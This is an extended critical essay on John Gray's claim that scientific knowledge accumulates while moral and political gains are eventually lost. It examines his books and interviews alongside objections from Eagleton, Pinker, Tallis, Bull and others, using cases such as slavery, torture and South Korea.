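# John Gray on why science accumulates and ethics and politics do not

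## What Gray means by progress

John Gray (born 1948) is a British political philosopher, best known for arguing that belief in human progress is an illusion. He thinks science builds on its past results, but people sooner or later lose whatever they gain in ethics and politics. He taught at Essex and Oxford and then at the London School of Economics, where he was professor of European thought until he left academia around the start of 2008. His academic books include studies of John Stuart Mill, Friedrich Hayek and Isaiah Berlin. He took value pluralism from Berlin, the Oxford historian of ideas. This is the view that there are several basic human goods, which conflict, so nobody can have all of them together. Gray first wrote for a general audience in *False Dawn* (1998), an attack on global capitalism that by his own account "fell dead from the press" (Reisz, 2009, *History goes on; human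 beings don't change very much*). *Straw Dogs* (2002), a book of short essays against humanism and the belief in progress, won him a wide readership.

### The definition

Gray uses the word "progress" more narrowly than most people, who apply it to any change for the better. In Conversations with Tyler's *John Gray on Pessimism, Liberalism, and Theism* (October 2023), he told the economist Tyler Cowen that a period in which things get a bit better and then get worse again is only a blip. Progress means that people largely keep what they achieved in the past while they go on improving, whereas an improvement is any change for the better, even one that people later lose. Gray finds cumulative advance in science, where new gains build on earlier ones that people have kept.

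He has also defined progress more strictly. In an interview with VICE about *The Silence of Animals* (2013), he said that each achievement must serve as the basis for the next and that the whole must become "more and more irreversible". He spoke to Reisz of "all-but-irreversible" advance. A stricter definition makes it easier to show that ethics falls short, but it is also harder for science to meet. In *An illusion with a future* (2004), an essay for the journal *Daedalus*, Gray wrote that only an almost unimaginable catastrophe could stop the advance of science. But in 2023 he told Cowen that the collapse of a civilisation often reverses scientific and technological progress too, and that people have lost skills and knowledge many times in the last 3,000 years. The looser test, that people keep most of what they have gained, is therefore fairer. Science usually passes it, as Gray's contrast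 with ethics and politics requires.

Gray calls the belief in progress humanism, which causes some confusion. In *Straw Dogs* he defines a humanist as someone who thinks that humans can use growing scientific knowledge to free themselves from the limits that bind other animals. Whereof One Can Speak's *Straw Dogs*, a blog review of the book, compares this with how the charity Humanists UK describes its own outlook, as trust in scientific method, an ethics of reason and empathy, and the search for meaning without an afterlife. That description does not include a belief in progress, so a member of Humanists UK could reject everything Gray calls humanism. Gray, an atheist who sees no purpose in the universe, also accepts a fair amount of what the charity teaches.

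Meliorism is the milder belief that human effort can make the world steadily better, though not necessarily perfect. Gray counts it among the defining features of liberalism. The hardest question about his definition is whether his argument applies to meliorists as well as utopians.

### Four claims to keep apart

Gray takes a different position on each of four claims that readers easily run together.

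Gray readily accepts that human life sometimes gets better. He told Cowen that he had never argued otherwise, citing anaesthetic dentistry and his own cataract surgery a few months before. In the VICE interview he also called the abolition of torture and the emancipation of women and homosexuals advances that he strongly supports, and added that they can be "easily swept away".

Gray wrote in 2004 that "no one imagines progress to be inevitable." *What Progress Narratives Gain Us, and What They Cost* (Levy 2026), a lecture in political theory, gives him some support, arguing that belief in inevitable progress was rarer in the Enlightenment than people now tend to assume. On Levy's reading, even Immanuel Kant did not treat moral progress as an established fact. Kant thought that people have to believe in it to act morally, much as he thought they have to believe in God.

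Gray denies that gains in ethics and politics can accumulate as scientific knowledge does. In a passage from *Heresies* (2004), quoted at length in an E-International Relations study of his thought, he writes that it is not a mistake to think human life can improve, only to think the improvement can ever be cumulative. He rules out even "an inch by inch crawl to a better world". He has not always held to this. He told Cowen that ethical and political progress is far more fragile than the scientific kind, "but it does occur", which concedes the point on his own definition of progress. He was probably using the word "progress" loosely, since a minute earlier he had spoken of "improvement or progress" as if they were the same. If he meant it strictly, his contrast shrinks to the claim that moral gains decay faster than scientific ones, which would be much easier to defend but less startling.

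Finally, Gray rejects the relativist claim that there are no universal values. If relativism were true, he argues, nobody could call one period better or worse than another, and talk of decline would make as little sense as talk of progress. Like Berlin, he holds that ultimate values are objective but conflict with one another. *A Philosopher with a Difference*, in The Wilson Quarterly, quotes a passage to this effect from his book on Berlin. He thinks no single way of life is best for everyone, but some are bad for everyone. His list of generic evils, which E-International Relations takes from *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000), includes torture, genocide, persecution, preventable disease and lasting poverty. This fits awkwardly with *Straw Dogs*, where Gray says that ideas of justice are as timeless as fashions in hats. Perhaps he means that theories of justice change while torture remains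 evil, but the book's aphoristic style makes it hard to be sure.

### The argument in steps

Gray told Cowen that he no longer organises his books around theses, and readers have to assemble the argument for themselves. The *Daedalus* essay comes closest to stating it whole. It runs roughly like this:

1. Scientific knowledge accumulates.
2. Human needs, and the conflicts among them, do not change.
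3. Ethics and politics manage those conflicts and do not solve them.
4. So gains in ethics and politics do not last.
5. So more knowledge brings more power and no lasting moral advance.

For step 1, Gray relies on the growth of human power. There are more humans alive than ever, and they are changing the climate, so he thinks it is pointless to doubt scientific knowledge, even if philosophers dispute whether science gives a true picture of the world. Step 2 is slightly stronger than his own wording, which is that human needs "stay much the same". Step 3 comes from his pluralism, since if basic goods conflict, no arrangement can permanently satisfy them all. He summarized this view to Sullivan (2023), in *Transcript*, by describing politics as a series of "temporary and partial remedies for recurring human evils".

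Step 4 does not follow from the three before it. Medical knowledge accumulates even though doctors manage ageing without ending it. People might likewise get steadily better at handling conflicts that never go away, by passing on what they had learned about courts, elections or truces. Gray adds that the skills of ethics and politics are "not easily transmitted", so each generation has to learn them afresh. His argument depends heavily on this claim, because an unchanging human nature would not be enough to establish step 4 on its own.

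Step 5 also needs support, because knowledge would bring more than power if it changed what people want or made them more reasonable in pursuing it. Gray thinks it does neither. He told Cowen that the Book of Genesis preserves a neglected truth, that knowledge is ethically neutral and people can use it for good or bad purposes.

### Anaesthesia as a test case

Gray is fond of a remark by the nineteenth-century essayist Thomas De Quincey that toothache accounts for a quarter of all human suffering, or possibly a third (Gray says he can never remember which). In *The Silence of Animals by John Gray*, published in the Los Angeles Review of Books, the philosopher Simon Critchley notes that Gray agrees science progresses and painless dentistry is a good thing.

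Suppose a dentist numbs a patient's jaw before pulling a tooth. The patient suffers less, which is an improvement even if no dentist ever uses the method again. The improvement becomes progress when dentists write the method down and train others in it, and their successors find safer drugs without having to rediscover numbing, as happened with anaesthesia.

Suppose a government passes a law entitling prisoners to the same pain relief as everyone else. The law is an improvement on the day it takes effect, but it would count as progress only if it outlasted a war or a change of regime and later reformers built on it. Gray's argument implies that the law will eventually be lost, while the chemistry of pain relief will remain in textbooks, available to interrogators as well as dentists.

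However, less toothache is a lasting change in how people live as well as in what they know. Gray describes believers in progress as hoping to improve "the human condition" without limit, and if the human condition includes dental health, part of that hope has come true. An *Economist* reviewer, whom Grunberg quotes on his blog, made a similar objection to *Seven Types of Atheism* (2018). Gray had written that readers would struggle to find "any continuing strand of improvement" in human society, and the reviewer pointed to the history of medicine. The reviewer's objection to that claim is plainly right. Gray can reply that medicine is applied science, which he has always placed on the cumulative side. But then step 5 can only concern how people treat one another, and it leaves open whether their lives go better.

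### Eagleton's straw man

The literary critic Terry Eagleton, reviewing *Straw Dogs* in the *Guardian* in September 2002, had already made fun of Gray for attacking progress over some 150 pages and only then granting that anaesthetics are useful. His main charge was that Gray had invented his opponent. Eagleton argued that the "starry-eyed rationalist" Gray attacks died out with John Stuart Mill, and that Gray has to pretend this figure "still rules the world".

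The *Daedalus* essay, published two years later, contains an answer. Gray describes the secular humanists of his own day as chastened. They have learned from the twentieth century to expect society to improve slowly, and most of them prefer piecemeal reform to revolution. He names John Dewey, Bertrand Russell, Karl Popper and Jürgen Habermas, all of whom wrote after Mill's death. Gray's criticism applies to them because they hope to repeat in ethics and politics the kind of advance that science has made, even if they are not naively optimistic and do not think progress inevitable.

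The answer does show that such people exist. In *Fifty Shades of Black*, written some fifteen years after *Straw Dogs*, Tallis attacks Gray in defence of this same hope, that well-intentioned rational action can bring about progress. But this does not show that they rule the world. Eagleton's complaint still has some force against the claim in *Straw Dogs* that belief in progress is the hope of "nearly everybody nowadays". According to E-International Relations, the political theorist Glyn Morgan accepts that many people see science and technology as the vehicles of progress, but thinks this belief is often secondary to other modern myths, such as those of modern spirituality.

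Gray's view is harder to defend against the modest meliorist than against the rationalist in Eagleton's review. The meliorist accepts that any reform may fail, and thinks only that effort tends to leave people better off and that with care they can keep most of their gains. The *Daedalus* essay offers little against this position beyond the assertion that piecemeal reformers share the revolutionary's aim of remaking the world. Some may, but a reformer who simply wants fewer children to go hungry next year does not.

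Gray considers whether people might keep a humbler idea of progress, since the hope of a better future may have helped to end slavery. He doubts that such an idea could withstand human passions once people feel that their vital needs are under threat. He also thinks belief in progress does harm, and told Reisz that it works like a narcotic, dulling people to dangers such as economic collapse or the rise of the far right. That is a fair warning to the complacent, but a meliorist who thinks gains need defending has no reason to be complacent. In *The Perils of Believing in Progress*, Levy (2026) observes that few people will work for progress if it seems impossible or inevitable, and she believes it is neither.

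Cowen put something close to her case to Gray in 2023, asking why we shouldn't build things, stay cautiously optimistic, and take comfort in having today's problems rather than those of the year 1000. He pointed out that South Korea in 1960 was as poor as Central Africa. Gray's reply was much better than the one in the essay. He said that such optimism depends on stable institutions, which most people in history have not had. History is full of fifty-year stretches in which life got much better until war or pestilence wiped out the gains, he said, but economists and social theorists draw nearly all their evidence from the last 300 years. He recalled meeting Californians in the 1980s who planned to have their bodies frozen for later revival, and who found him appallingly pessimistic when he asked why they assumed that the company, the contract and American capitalism itself would still be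 there in a century.

The question shows that the meliorist cannot take stability for granted, but not that she is wrong. She never promised that gains would survive everything, and fifty good years are worth having for the people who live through them. She and Gray now mostly disagree about how much each collapse destroys. If people generally have to begin again from nothing, he is right, but if they generally rebuild from some of what the last generation left them, step 4 is false as it stands, however often the collapses come.

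## Why Gray thinks scientific gains last and moral gains do not

Scientists build on the previous generation's work. In the *Daedalus* essay, Gray gives his main explanation of why people fail to do the same in ethics and politics, starting from what science has achieved.

### Growing power as evidence

Gray writes that human knowledge grew intermittently for most of history, and that its growth has become continuous and accelerating only in modern times. He takes the growth of human power as proof of this. That increase in power also suggests that people have kept what they learned, since nobody could run a power station without techniques that earlier engineers worked out and wrote down.

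But human power does not explain why science accumulates. Gray comes closer to an explanation in *Delusions of peace* (2011), his review of a book by the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, where he suggests that science may be "the cumulative elimination of error". If an engineer relies on a false theory of metal fatigue, something will eventually break, and other engineers will drop the theory. Gray sees nothing comparable in politics. He says that racist and utopian ideas keep coming back, and points to the return of antisemitism in Europe after communism.

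### Why people have to relearn politics

Gray expects less of ethics and politics than of science because values conflict, political skills are hard to pass on, and human needs stay much the same.

Gray has in mind conflicts between universal values. Justice clashes with mercy, equality with excellence, and personal autonomy with social cohesion. Some goods even depend on evils, as peace may depend on an earlier conquest. This is a good argument against expecting a perfect society, and it explains why people who have settled on one balance later want what they gave up. But it does not show that they must lose their moral gains, since voters can swing between autonomy and cohesion for a century and keep a ban on torture throughout.

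The skills that Gray thinks each generation must relearn are practical. He told Reisz that politics is and should be "shabby", meaning that most of the good it does comes through compromises, deals and negotiations. A negotiator cannot pass on judgement the way a chemist passes on a formula. But surgery is also a practical skill that every new surgeon has to learn, and surgeons today are far better than those of 1850 because they train under experienced colleagues, follow written procedures and record how many patients die. So the need to relearn a skill does not by itself explain why people would lose it.

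Unchanging human needs partly explain the difference. Humans long for peace, Gray writes, but "they are excited by violence", and they will go to war when they think something vital is at stake. Hardly anyone stands to gain from forgetting how to anaesthetise a patient, but a government frightened of terrorists may think it has a lot to gain from forgetting why it banned torture. On this reading, moral gains disappear partly because someone powerful wants to be rid of them. Gray does not put it quite like this, but it is probably the best version of his argument.

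### Slavery

Slavery and torture are Gray's standard examples. Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire by an act of 1833, the United States followed in 1865 and Brazil in 1888. But in the twentieth century, Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union subjected millions of people to forced labour. The Nation's review of Gray's work, *The Gray Zone*, adds Jim Crow, the racial segregation that white southerners built after Reconstruction, the period in which the federal government had protected the rights of freed slaves. When VICE's interviewer suggested that the West had merely outsourced slavery to the workers who make its clothes, Gray agreed and added that "we've changed the name".

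The latest official estimate, given in Walk Free's *Global findings*, is that 49.6 million people were in modern slavery on any given day in 2021, or about six in every thousand people. According to IOM's *50 Million People Worldwide in Modern Slavery*, 28 million of them were in forced labour and 22 million in forced marriages, and the total had grown by ten million since 2016.

These are terrible numbers, but they support Gray less than they seem to. Forced labour accounted for only 2.7 million of the increase, according to Freedom Collaborative's *The number of people in modern slavery has increased to 50 million*. Most of the rest was in forced marriage, which the abolition laws of the nineteenth century did not cover. Those laws ended the legal ownership of people, which has not returned in Britain, the United States or Brazil. A court could return a runaway to a slave owner who asked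 in 1800, but runaways can now seek the court's protection, at least on paper. Many garment workers have miserable jobs, but calling them all slaves hides the difference between those who can quit and those who cannot.

The writer Kenan Malik (2013), in *Dissecting John Gray's Anatomy*, replies to Gray that the abhorrence people now feel for slavery and torture is itself moral progress. That seems right, though abhorrence of torture did not prevent its return.

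### Torture

European states began to abolish torture in the eighteenth century, and in the twentieth they wrote the ban into treaties. The United States ratified the United Nations convention against torture in 1994. Eight years later, lawyers in George W. Bush's administration approved waterboarding, in which interrogators bring a prisoner close to drowning.

*A Modest Proposal* (Gray, 2003), a satire published in February 2003, congratulated the Harvard lawyer Alan Dershowitz on opening "a new phase in the evolution of liberal values" with his arguments about torture. Gray has often cited it since. In *This Week's Big Questions* (2013), he recalled that even readers who recognized the satire thought it perversely pessimistic, and that photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq came out less than a year later. The photographs actually appeared fourteen months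 later, in April 2004, though the abuse itself began within the year. The piece was less prophetic than he makes it sound, because the debate about torture had already started, but he saw where it was going when many liberals did not.

Gray concludes that people can lose the prohibition of torture "in the blink of an eye". But Bush's officials never repealed it. They had lawyers argue that waterboarding was not torture, and they would hardly have needed that argument if the ban had lost all its force. Barack Obama ended the interrogation programme in January 2009.

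In early 2015 Gray told Vice that torture was now "part of the system", and that within five to ten years an American presidential candidate might campaign on fully legalising waterboarding and win. Less than two years later, Donald Trump won the presidency after promising to bring back waterboarding and worse. Gray's forecast about the voters was good, but Trump did not bring waterboarding back in his first term. His defence secretary opposed it, and a law that Congress had passed in late 2015 still limited interrogators to the methods in an army manual, which forbids waterboarding.

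### Whether science is any safer

In 2023 Gray qualified his claim about scientific progress. He allowed that collapsing civilisations lose knowledge, and he told Cowen that he greatly respected people such as Peter Thiel, the venture capitalist who co-founded PayPal, who think science and technology have stagnated. That same month Thiel lectured in Oxford, and Gray opened their conversation afterwards by summarising Thiel's thesis. According to the transcript, *John Gray and Peter Thiel* (2024), he said that the evidence does not support the usual contrast between science that progresses and politics that does not, because science and technology, outside a few narrow fields, have been stuck for about fifty years. Gray would have to give up half of his best-known argument if he accepted this thesis, and he seems to have been sympathetic to it without being committed to it. Later in the conversation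 he lists "stagnation in science" among the big problems that politicians ignore.

Thiel offers partly economic evidence, saying that the supposed acceleration of technology does not show up in income per head. He also says that smartphones distract people from the hundred-year-old subway they are riding in. He doubts that scientists have run out of ideas, and blames risk aversion, bureaucracy and overreliance on peer review. Recent mathematics is hard to reconcile with this view. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people leaning heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months, including the Riemann hypothesis. Theorems stay proved, so such gains are about as secure as any in human knowledge.

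If science stagnated, scientists would keep their old results and add few new ones, whereas a collapse destroys the results along with the people who could use them. Even a proof that survived would be useless if nobody could follow it. Both possibilities make science depend on politics. If timid funders and reviewers can hold up research for fifty years, scientific progress requires well-run institutions, and people have to maintain those with the same skills that Gray says can be lost.

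The difference between science and ethics therefore looks like one of degree. People keep scientific knowledge longer because it is easier to write down and test, and because few of them want to get rid of it. That difference is still large enough to support much of what Gray says about politics, but it does not support a rule that scientific gains accumulate and moral gains never do.

### Pinker and the decline of violence

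Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, which Gray reviewed in 2011, contains the best-known evidence against Gray's view of ethics. Pinker estimates that violence caused about 15 per cent of deaths in societies without a state, against about 3 per cent worldwide in the twentieth century, including world wars and genocides. Homicide rates in Europe fell between tenfold and fiftyfold from the late Middle Ages to the twentieth century. The great powers have largely stopped fighting one another since the Second World War, a period Pinker calls the Long Peace.

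In his review, Gray argued that rich countries had exported their conflicts, much as they exported their pollution, and listed wars from Korea and Angola to Afghanistan. He also objected to Pinker's account of how American streets became safer, which partly credited the imprisonment of more than two million people. He criticized Pinker again in the *Guardian* in March 2015, calling the statistics "murky", complaining that they left out a vast range of casualties, and comparing them to the obsidian mirrors in which Aztec soothsayers looked for the future. Pinker replied that Gray was "howlingly, flat-earth, couldn't-be-more-wrong wrong". The science writer John Horgan describes the exchange in *Steven Pinker, John Gray and the End of War*, published in Scientific American.

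The wars that rich countries exported are a good reason not to call those countries peaceful. They are a weaker objection to Pinker's worldwide totals, which include the dead of Korea and Angola. The complaint about missing casualties is more serious, because nobody has reliable numbers for people who died of hunger or disease in the wake of a war.

Horgan also notices that Gray, awkwardly for his own argument, accepts Pinker's claim that prehistoric people killed one another at higher rates than even the most violent modern societies. Horgan thinks archaeologists and anthropologists have contradicted this claim. But if Gray accepts it, he accepts a fall in violence that has lasted for thousands of years, which is hard to describe as recurring gain and loss.

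Gray has been more accurate about the near future. He told Vice in 2015 that the fighting in Ukraine could "very easily" grow into a larger war, and in 2022 Russia launched a full-scale invasion. The invasion bears out Gray's warning that the trends behind the Long Peace were "contingent and reversible", though it does not refute Pinker, who had always allowed that major wars might break out again.

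### Poverty, schooling and South Korea

Tallis relies on *Factfulness* (2018), by the Swedish physician Hans Rosling. In the twenty years before it appeared, the share of the world's people living in extreme poverty fell from 29 to 9 per cent. Infant mortality fell from 15 per cent in 1950 to 3 per cent in 2016. In the poorest countries, 60 per cent of girls were finishing primary school, but most people in Rosling's audiences guessed 20 per cent.

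Tallis calls this a decisive answer to Gray. It would refute the claim that nothing ever improves, but Gray does not make that claim. Gray can also credit science with much of the fall in infant deaths, since vaccines contributed a lot to it. The schooling of girls is harder for him to explain this way, because it required no scientific discovery, only a decision that girls should learn to read. The novelist Philip Hensher (2013), in *Be careful what you wish for*, makes a similar point about Britain, where black people, gay people and women had objectively worse opportunities sixty years earlier. He concedes that this progress is less uniform than progress in medicine, but says that people can witness it and even measure it.

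Gray usually answers that such periods are too short to prove anything. When Cowen raised the example of South Korea since 1960, Gray called it "a very narrow historical perspective" and pointed out that Japan had begun to modernise in the 1860s. He then made his point about wars undoing fifty years of gains.

Both men could cite later events in South Korea. In December 2024 the president declared martial law for the first time in more than forty years, showing that this can happen even in a rich democracy. Legislators voted it down within hours, while crowds gathered outside the parliament, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April. Many Koreans still remembered that soldiers had killed large numbers of protesters in the city of Gwangju under martial law in 1980.

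### Laws as moral memory

The best philosophical reply to Gray is that people can store what they have learned in laws and institutions, so their successors do not have to learn all of it again from experience. For example, a judge can apply a rule excluding confessions that police obtained by torture without having to rediscover why such confessions are unreliable.

The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell defend a theory of this kind in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018). They think humans evolved to be flexible, tending to extend moral concern to outsiders when they feel secure and to withdraw it when they sense threats such as disease, violence or scarcity. Institutions that keep those threats low can therefore sustain moral gains without any change in human nature. Gray could accept nearly all of this psychology, which is close to his own view of how people behave when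 vital needs seem to be at risk, but he doubts that the institutions will last.

Sometimes they fail for a long time and still turn out to be useful. The Fifteenth Amendment of 1870 forbade American states to deny anyone the vote because of race, and under Jim Crow the southern states got round it for most of a century. But nobody repealed it, and in 1965 Congress used it as the basis for the Voting Rights Act. (The Supreme Court struck down an important part of that act in 2013, so the story does not end happily for either side.)

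Gray seems to believe in this sort of memory. In *Political Myths*, a 2007 conversation in The Vienna Review, he said that torture in the Second World War was shameful but "didn't corrupt the society, because it wasn't legal". He added that torture should be clearly illegal, presumably because he thinks a law can preserve a moral standard even in years when people break it.

### Whether a pluralist can speak of regress

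Gray's value pluralism raises a doubt about his own examples. If basic values conflict and nothing ranks them, then nobody can say that a country has become better or worse overall by giving up some personal autonomy for more social cohesion. America's imprisonment of two million people, which came with fewer muggings, is a similar case. Gray clearly thinks this was no advance in civilisation, but a pluralist who also values safety would need to say more to justify that judgement.

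Torture is an easier case, because Gray counts it among the evils that are bad for everyone. A country that starts torturing prisoners and gains nothing by it has become worse in one way without improving in any other. Defenders of waterboarding would say that it made people safer, and Gray would then have to answer that some evils are too grave for such a gain to justify. Either way, he can call the return of torture a regress without ranking every other value.

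However, the same reasoning lets a pluralist speak of progress. A country that stops torturing prisoners, and never starts again, has improved in one respect without getting worse in any other. Pluralism limits how many comparisons people can make between societies, but it gives no reason to think decline is more likely than progress.

### From "can be lost" to "will be lost"

Gray told Reisz that "real gains can and will be lost". Hardly anyone disputes that gains can be lost. In Times Higher Education's *Liberal portions of blame*, a humanist critic who had interviewed Gray objected that few liberal humanists would deny that progress could reverse. Gray's claim that gains will be lost needs a further argument, which a list of past losses does not provide.

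To take invented numbers, if people have a 10 per cent chance of losing a moral gain in each generation, the chance that they still have it after *n* generations is 0.9ⁿ, which is about 35 per cent after ten generations and 4 per cent after thirty. Gray is therefore right that they will almost certainly lose it in the end. But the same is true of science if collapses can destroy knowledge. With a 1 per cent risk per generation, the chance of keeping a scientific result for thirty generations is 74 per cent, and it also shrinks towards zero over time.

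The calculation also leaves out recovery. If people who have lost the gain have an even chance of winning it back in each generation, then in the long run they will have it for five generations out of six. Gray would call this far too hopeful. In his most striking example of a slow recovery, he says that Europeans before Christianity did not persecute gay people and that this tolerance then vanished for 2,000 years. He exaggerates their tolerance, since Greeks and Romans accepted some relations between men and despised others. If recovery usually takes about eighty generations, as it did on his account, people will have the gain for only one generation in nine.

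Much therefore depends on how fast people recover from moral losses and whether better institutions make them rarer. Gray says little about either. The American government took seven years to give up waterboarding, while black southerners waited about three generations to regain the vote, but two cases are little evidence of how fast people usually recover.

Cowen also asked Gray why he did not bet against the stock market if the long boom was nearly over. Gray said he had done a bit of that, but that nobody can do it all the time, because the market does not always go down and a boom might last thirty or forty years.

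## How the case develops across three books

The *Daedalus* essay condenses an argument that Gray developed over three books, using different kinds of evidence in each. He starts from biology in *Straw Dogs*, turns to the history of religion and politics in *Black Mass* (2007), and relies mostly on novels and memoirs in *The Silence of Animals* (2013).

### *Straw Dogs*: an animal like the others

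Gray took his title from the Chinese sage Lao Tzu, who wrote that heaven and earth treat all creatures as straw dogs. Whereof One Can Speak notes that he begins by promising "a view of things in which humans are not central". If humans evolved like other animals, he argues, they can no more direct their future as a species than whales or gorillas can. Most educated people accept that humans evolved but reject this conclusion, and Gray blames Christianity. First Things' *Superstitious liberalism* quotes him calling the belief that free will sets humans apart "a Christian inheritance", and he thinks Darwin's theory would have troubled hardly anyone in Hindu India.

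He concludes from this that humanity is not a collective agent, a group that can form intentions and act on them as one. He puts this most bluntly in *Black Mass*, where he writes, "Humanity cannot advance or retreat, for humanity cannot act," because there are only "ephemeral struggling animals each with its own passions and illusions". The passage circulates online, often without a source, but Studio Tendra's *Posted without comment* attributes it to *Black Mass*, and Malcolm Bull quotes its central sentence in his review of the book for the London Review of Books.

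Spelled out, the reasoning is that using knowledge for a purpose requires someone who has that purpose and can act on it. A person can do that, and so can a government or a company, because it has ways of reaching decisions and people to carry them out. (Gray mentions only individuals in this passage, but many of his examples involve states.) The human species has no comparable way to make and carry out decisions. So when knowledge grows, particular people and groups, rather than humanity as a whole, acquire it and use it for their own purposes, which often include defeating one another.

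This is true, but it proves less than Gray wants. Humanity never decided to develop chemistry either. Individual chemists developed it, many of them rivals who wanted fame or money, and their results still accumulated. If science can progress without a collective agent, the lack of one cannot explain why ethics doesn't progress. Bull makes the related point that once all the drivers in a country keep to the same side of the road, nearly everyone benefits, and the convention lasts as long as the problem it solves.

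Gray's best answer, reconstructed here, is that some dangers require nearly every country to act together. A government can settle its own traffic rules, but it cannot stop climate change alone, and it has a reason to let others bear the cost. Even here he overstates the difficulty. In *John Gray in Conversation with Nick Hackworth*, he allowed that people might eradicate some evils, as they did smallpox, though he expected other versions to appear. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated against smallpox at the height of the Cold War without becoming a single agent, although the Soviet Union also secretly produced the virus as a weapon.

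Bull also objects to Gray's formula that history is neither progress nor decline but recurring gain and loss. We can't know that the gains and losses of a whole species cancel out if nobody can add them up. Gray would do better to say only that any gain can be lost.

### Kolyma

Gray's harshest evidence in *Straw Dogs* comes from Varlam Shalamov, a Russian writer who spent 17 years in Kolyma, a region of labour camps in north-eastern Siberia. According to New Humanist, his testimony is one of two accounts at the centre of the book. Neither friendship nor sympathy seems to have survived in the camps, and prisoners even lost the resolve to kill themselves. Shalamov recalled that a man sometimes had to "hurry so as not to lose his will to die".

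The other account is by Roman Frister, who was a 16-year-old prisoner in an Auschwitz labour camp when a senior inmate raped him and stole his cap. The guards shot anyone who came to roll call without one. Frister took the cap of a sleeping prisoner, and when he heard the shot he was "delighted to be alive".

Gray uses these stories to deny that people keep their moral freedom whatever happens to them. The stories also sharpen his contrast between ethics and science. Sergei Korolev, whose rocket launched the first satellite in 1957, had been a prisoner in Kolyma in 1939. He nearly died, but came out still knowing how to design rockets. Decency seems less durable. Shalamov wrote, in a list of what the camps had taught him, that hard labour, cold, hunger and beatings turn a man into a beast in three weeks. But he also wrote there that religious believers had kept a minimum of humanity, so even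 in Kolyma not everyone lost it.

New Humanist's reviewer replies that Shalamov and Frister were both defiant enough to turn their experiences into literature. Gray could answer that they wrote after their release, when moral reflection had become possible again, though this too is a reconstruction. That answer seems right, but it means decency can return when conditions improve. The lesson of Kolyma would then be to stop governments from building camps, and some countries have been much better at that than others.

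### Can a sceptic about reason believe Darwin?

Tallis accuses Gray of refuting himself. Gray says Darwin showed that the mind serves "evolutionary success not truth", and Tallis asks why anyone should then believe Darwin's theory, which is the product of a mind. Tallis doubts the neuroscience that Gray cites against free will for the same reason, since neuroscientists must be as irrational as everyone else if Gray is right.

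Gray did not answer this directly in his conversation with Hackworth, though he said he was "not a sceptic or relativist" about science. His best reply, again a reconstruction, builds on his idea of science as the elimination of error. A single mind may be unreliable, but scientists test one another's ideas against a world that their wishes cannot change. People discovered optical illusions by using their eyes and checking what they saw with rulers. In the same way, someone can accept Darwin's theory while distrusting the kind of mind that produced it.

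This does not help much with Gray's claims about history, because nobody can rerun the twentieth century to check them. Sometimes he avoids the difficulty by claiming very little. He told The Quietus' *Myth Congeniality* that he was not trying to convince readers of anything in *Straw Dogs* or *The Silence of Animals*. But in *Reply to Critics*, Gray (2006) says the task of political theory is to frame "a true view of humans and their circumstances". If he thinks his view is true, he should give readers reasons to believe it, and Tallis is entitled to ask where those reasons come from.

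### *Black Mass*: salvation without God

In the *Daedalus* essay, Gray had already traced belief in progress to Christian hope and the success of science. In *Black Mass*, he develops this into a political history. "Modern politics is a chapter in the history of religion," he writes in the excerpt Macmillan published. He means that modern political faiths are secular beliefs that keep the structure of religious ones.

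The first Christians expected God to end sickness, hunger and war very soon. Later theologians treated this as a metaphor, but medieval mass movements still took it literally. In the sixteenth century, John of Leiden's followers seized the German city of Münster, abolished private property and set up a harsh theocracy. Gray learned about these movements from the historian Norman Cohn, as he told Alec Ash in *Critiques of Utopia and Apocalypse*. Cohn had helped to debrief senior Nazis and noticed that some were happy to have destroyed so much, even in defeat. The French Jacobins and the Bolsheviks hated traditional religion, but Gray thinks they expected the same break in history as the first Christians, brought about by humans instead of God.

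*Black Mass* adds the argument that politicians borrow the authority of science. Communists appealed to historical materialism, Marx's theory that economic forces drive history through a series of stages, and Nazis appealed to "scientific racism". Gray calls the first a "cod-science" and the second a "farrago". He also finds pseudo-science in the neoconservative theory that the whole world was converging on democracy or the free market, which he thinks ended in the bloodshed of the Iraq war.

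Political leaders who believe they have science behind them can dismiss opponents as ignorant and keep a theory after it fails. Stalin backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, and the geneticist Nikolai Vavilov died in a Soviet prison in 1943. But Gray himself calls the scientific claims of communism and Nazism fraudulent, so the crimes of those regimes are a good argument against fake science in politics but a much weaker one against learning from experience.

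His comments on Iraq even assume that politicians can learn. He told Hackworth that supporters of the war might have reconsidered if they had studied the difficulties the British had there in the 1920s. That political knowledge was some eighty years old and available to anyone planning the invasion.

### Whether a religious origin counts against a belief

Gray extends the charge to people who hope only for slow improvement. He grants that they seem the opposite of people who await the end of the world, but says both believe in myths "which answer the human need for meaning". He told The Vienna Review that the idea of progress is "religious, not secular, and specifically Christian".

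Bull objects that Gray writes as if this origin made the belief false, without arguing that it does. Many useful concepts have religious origins. Bull's examples include sovereignty and pluralism, and Gray would hardly want to give up pluralism.

Scholars also dispute where belief in progress came from. The philosopher Karl Löwith argued in 1949 that it derives from Christian faith in a future goal. Hans Blumenberg replied that Christians were waiting for an event to break into history from outside, while believers in progress extrapolate from what people have already achieved. He suggested that the idea might have come from astronomy, which needs observations made centuries apart. If so, people came to believe in progress partly because they saw a science accumulate knowledge.

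Gray has a reasonable answer to the main objection, though he gives only part of it himself. Following Freud, he calls progress an illusion, meaning a belief people hold because it consoles them, whether or not it is true. He can therefore say that the religious origin of the belief in progress explains why people hold it more firmly than the evidence warrants. That would be a good reason to look at the evidence again, but whether the belief is true would still depend on the evidence. If a religious origin were enough to discredit a belief, it would also count against Gray's own outlook, which takes one of its main ideas, that knowledge brings evil as well as good, from Genesis.

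### From utopia to ordinary reform

The critic Richard King, in *Prophet of gloom*, thinks that Gray's conclusions about utopias do not apply to ordinary reform. He accepts that a perfect society is unattainable and that attempts to build one by science tend to end in murder, but he thinks people can try to improve things without believing they can make them perfect. King also finds Gray's examples too odd to support a general lesson. In *The Immortalization Commission* (2011), for instance, Gray wrote about Bolsheviks who hoped to conquer death.

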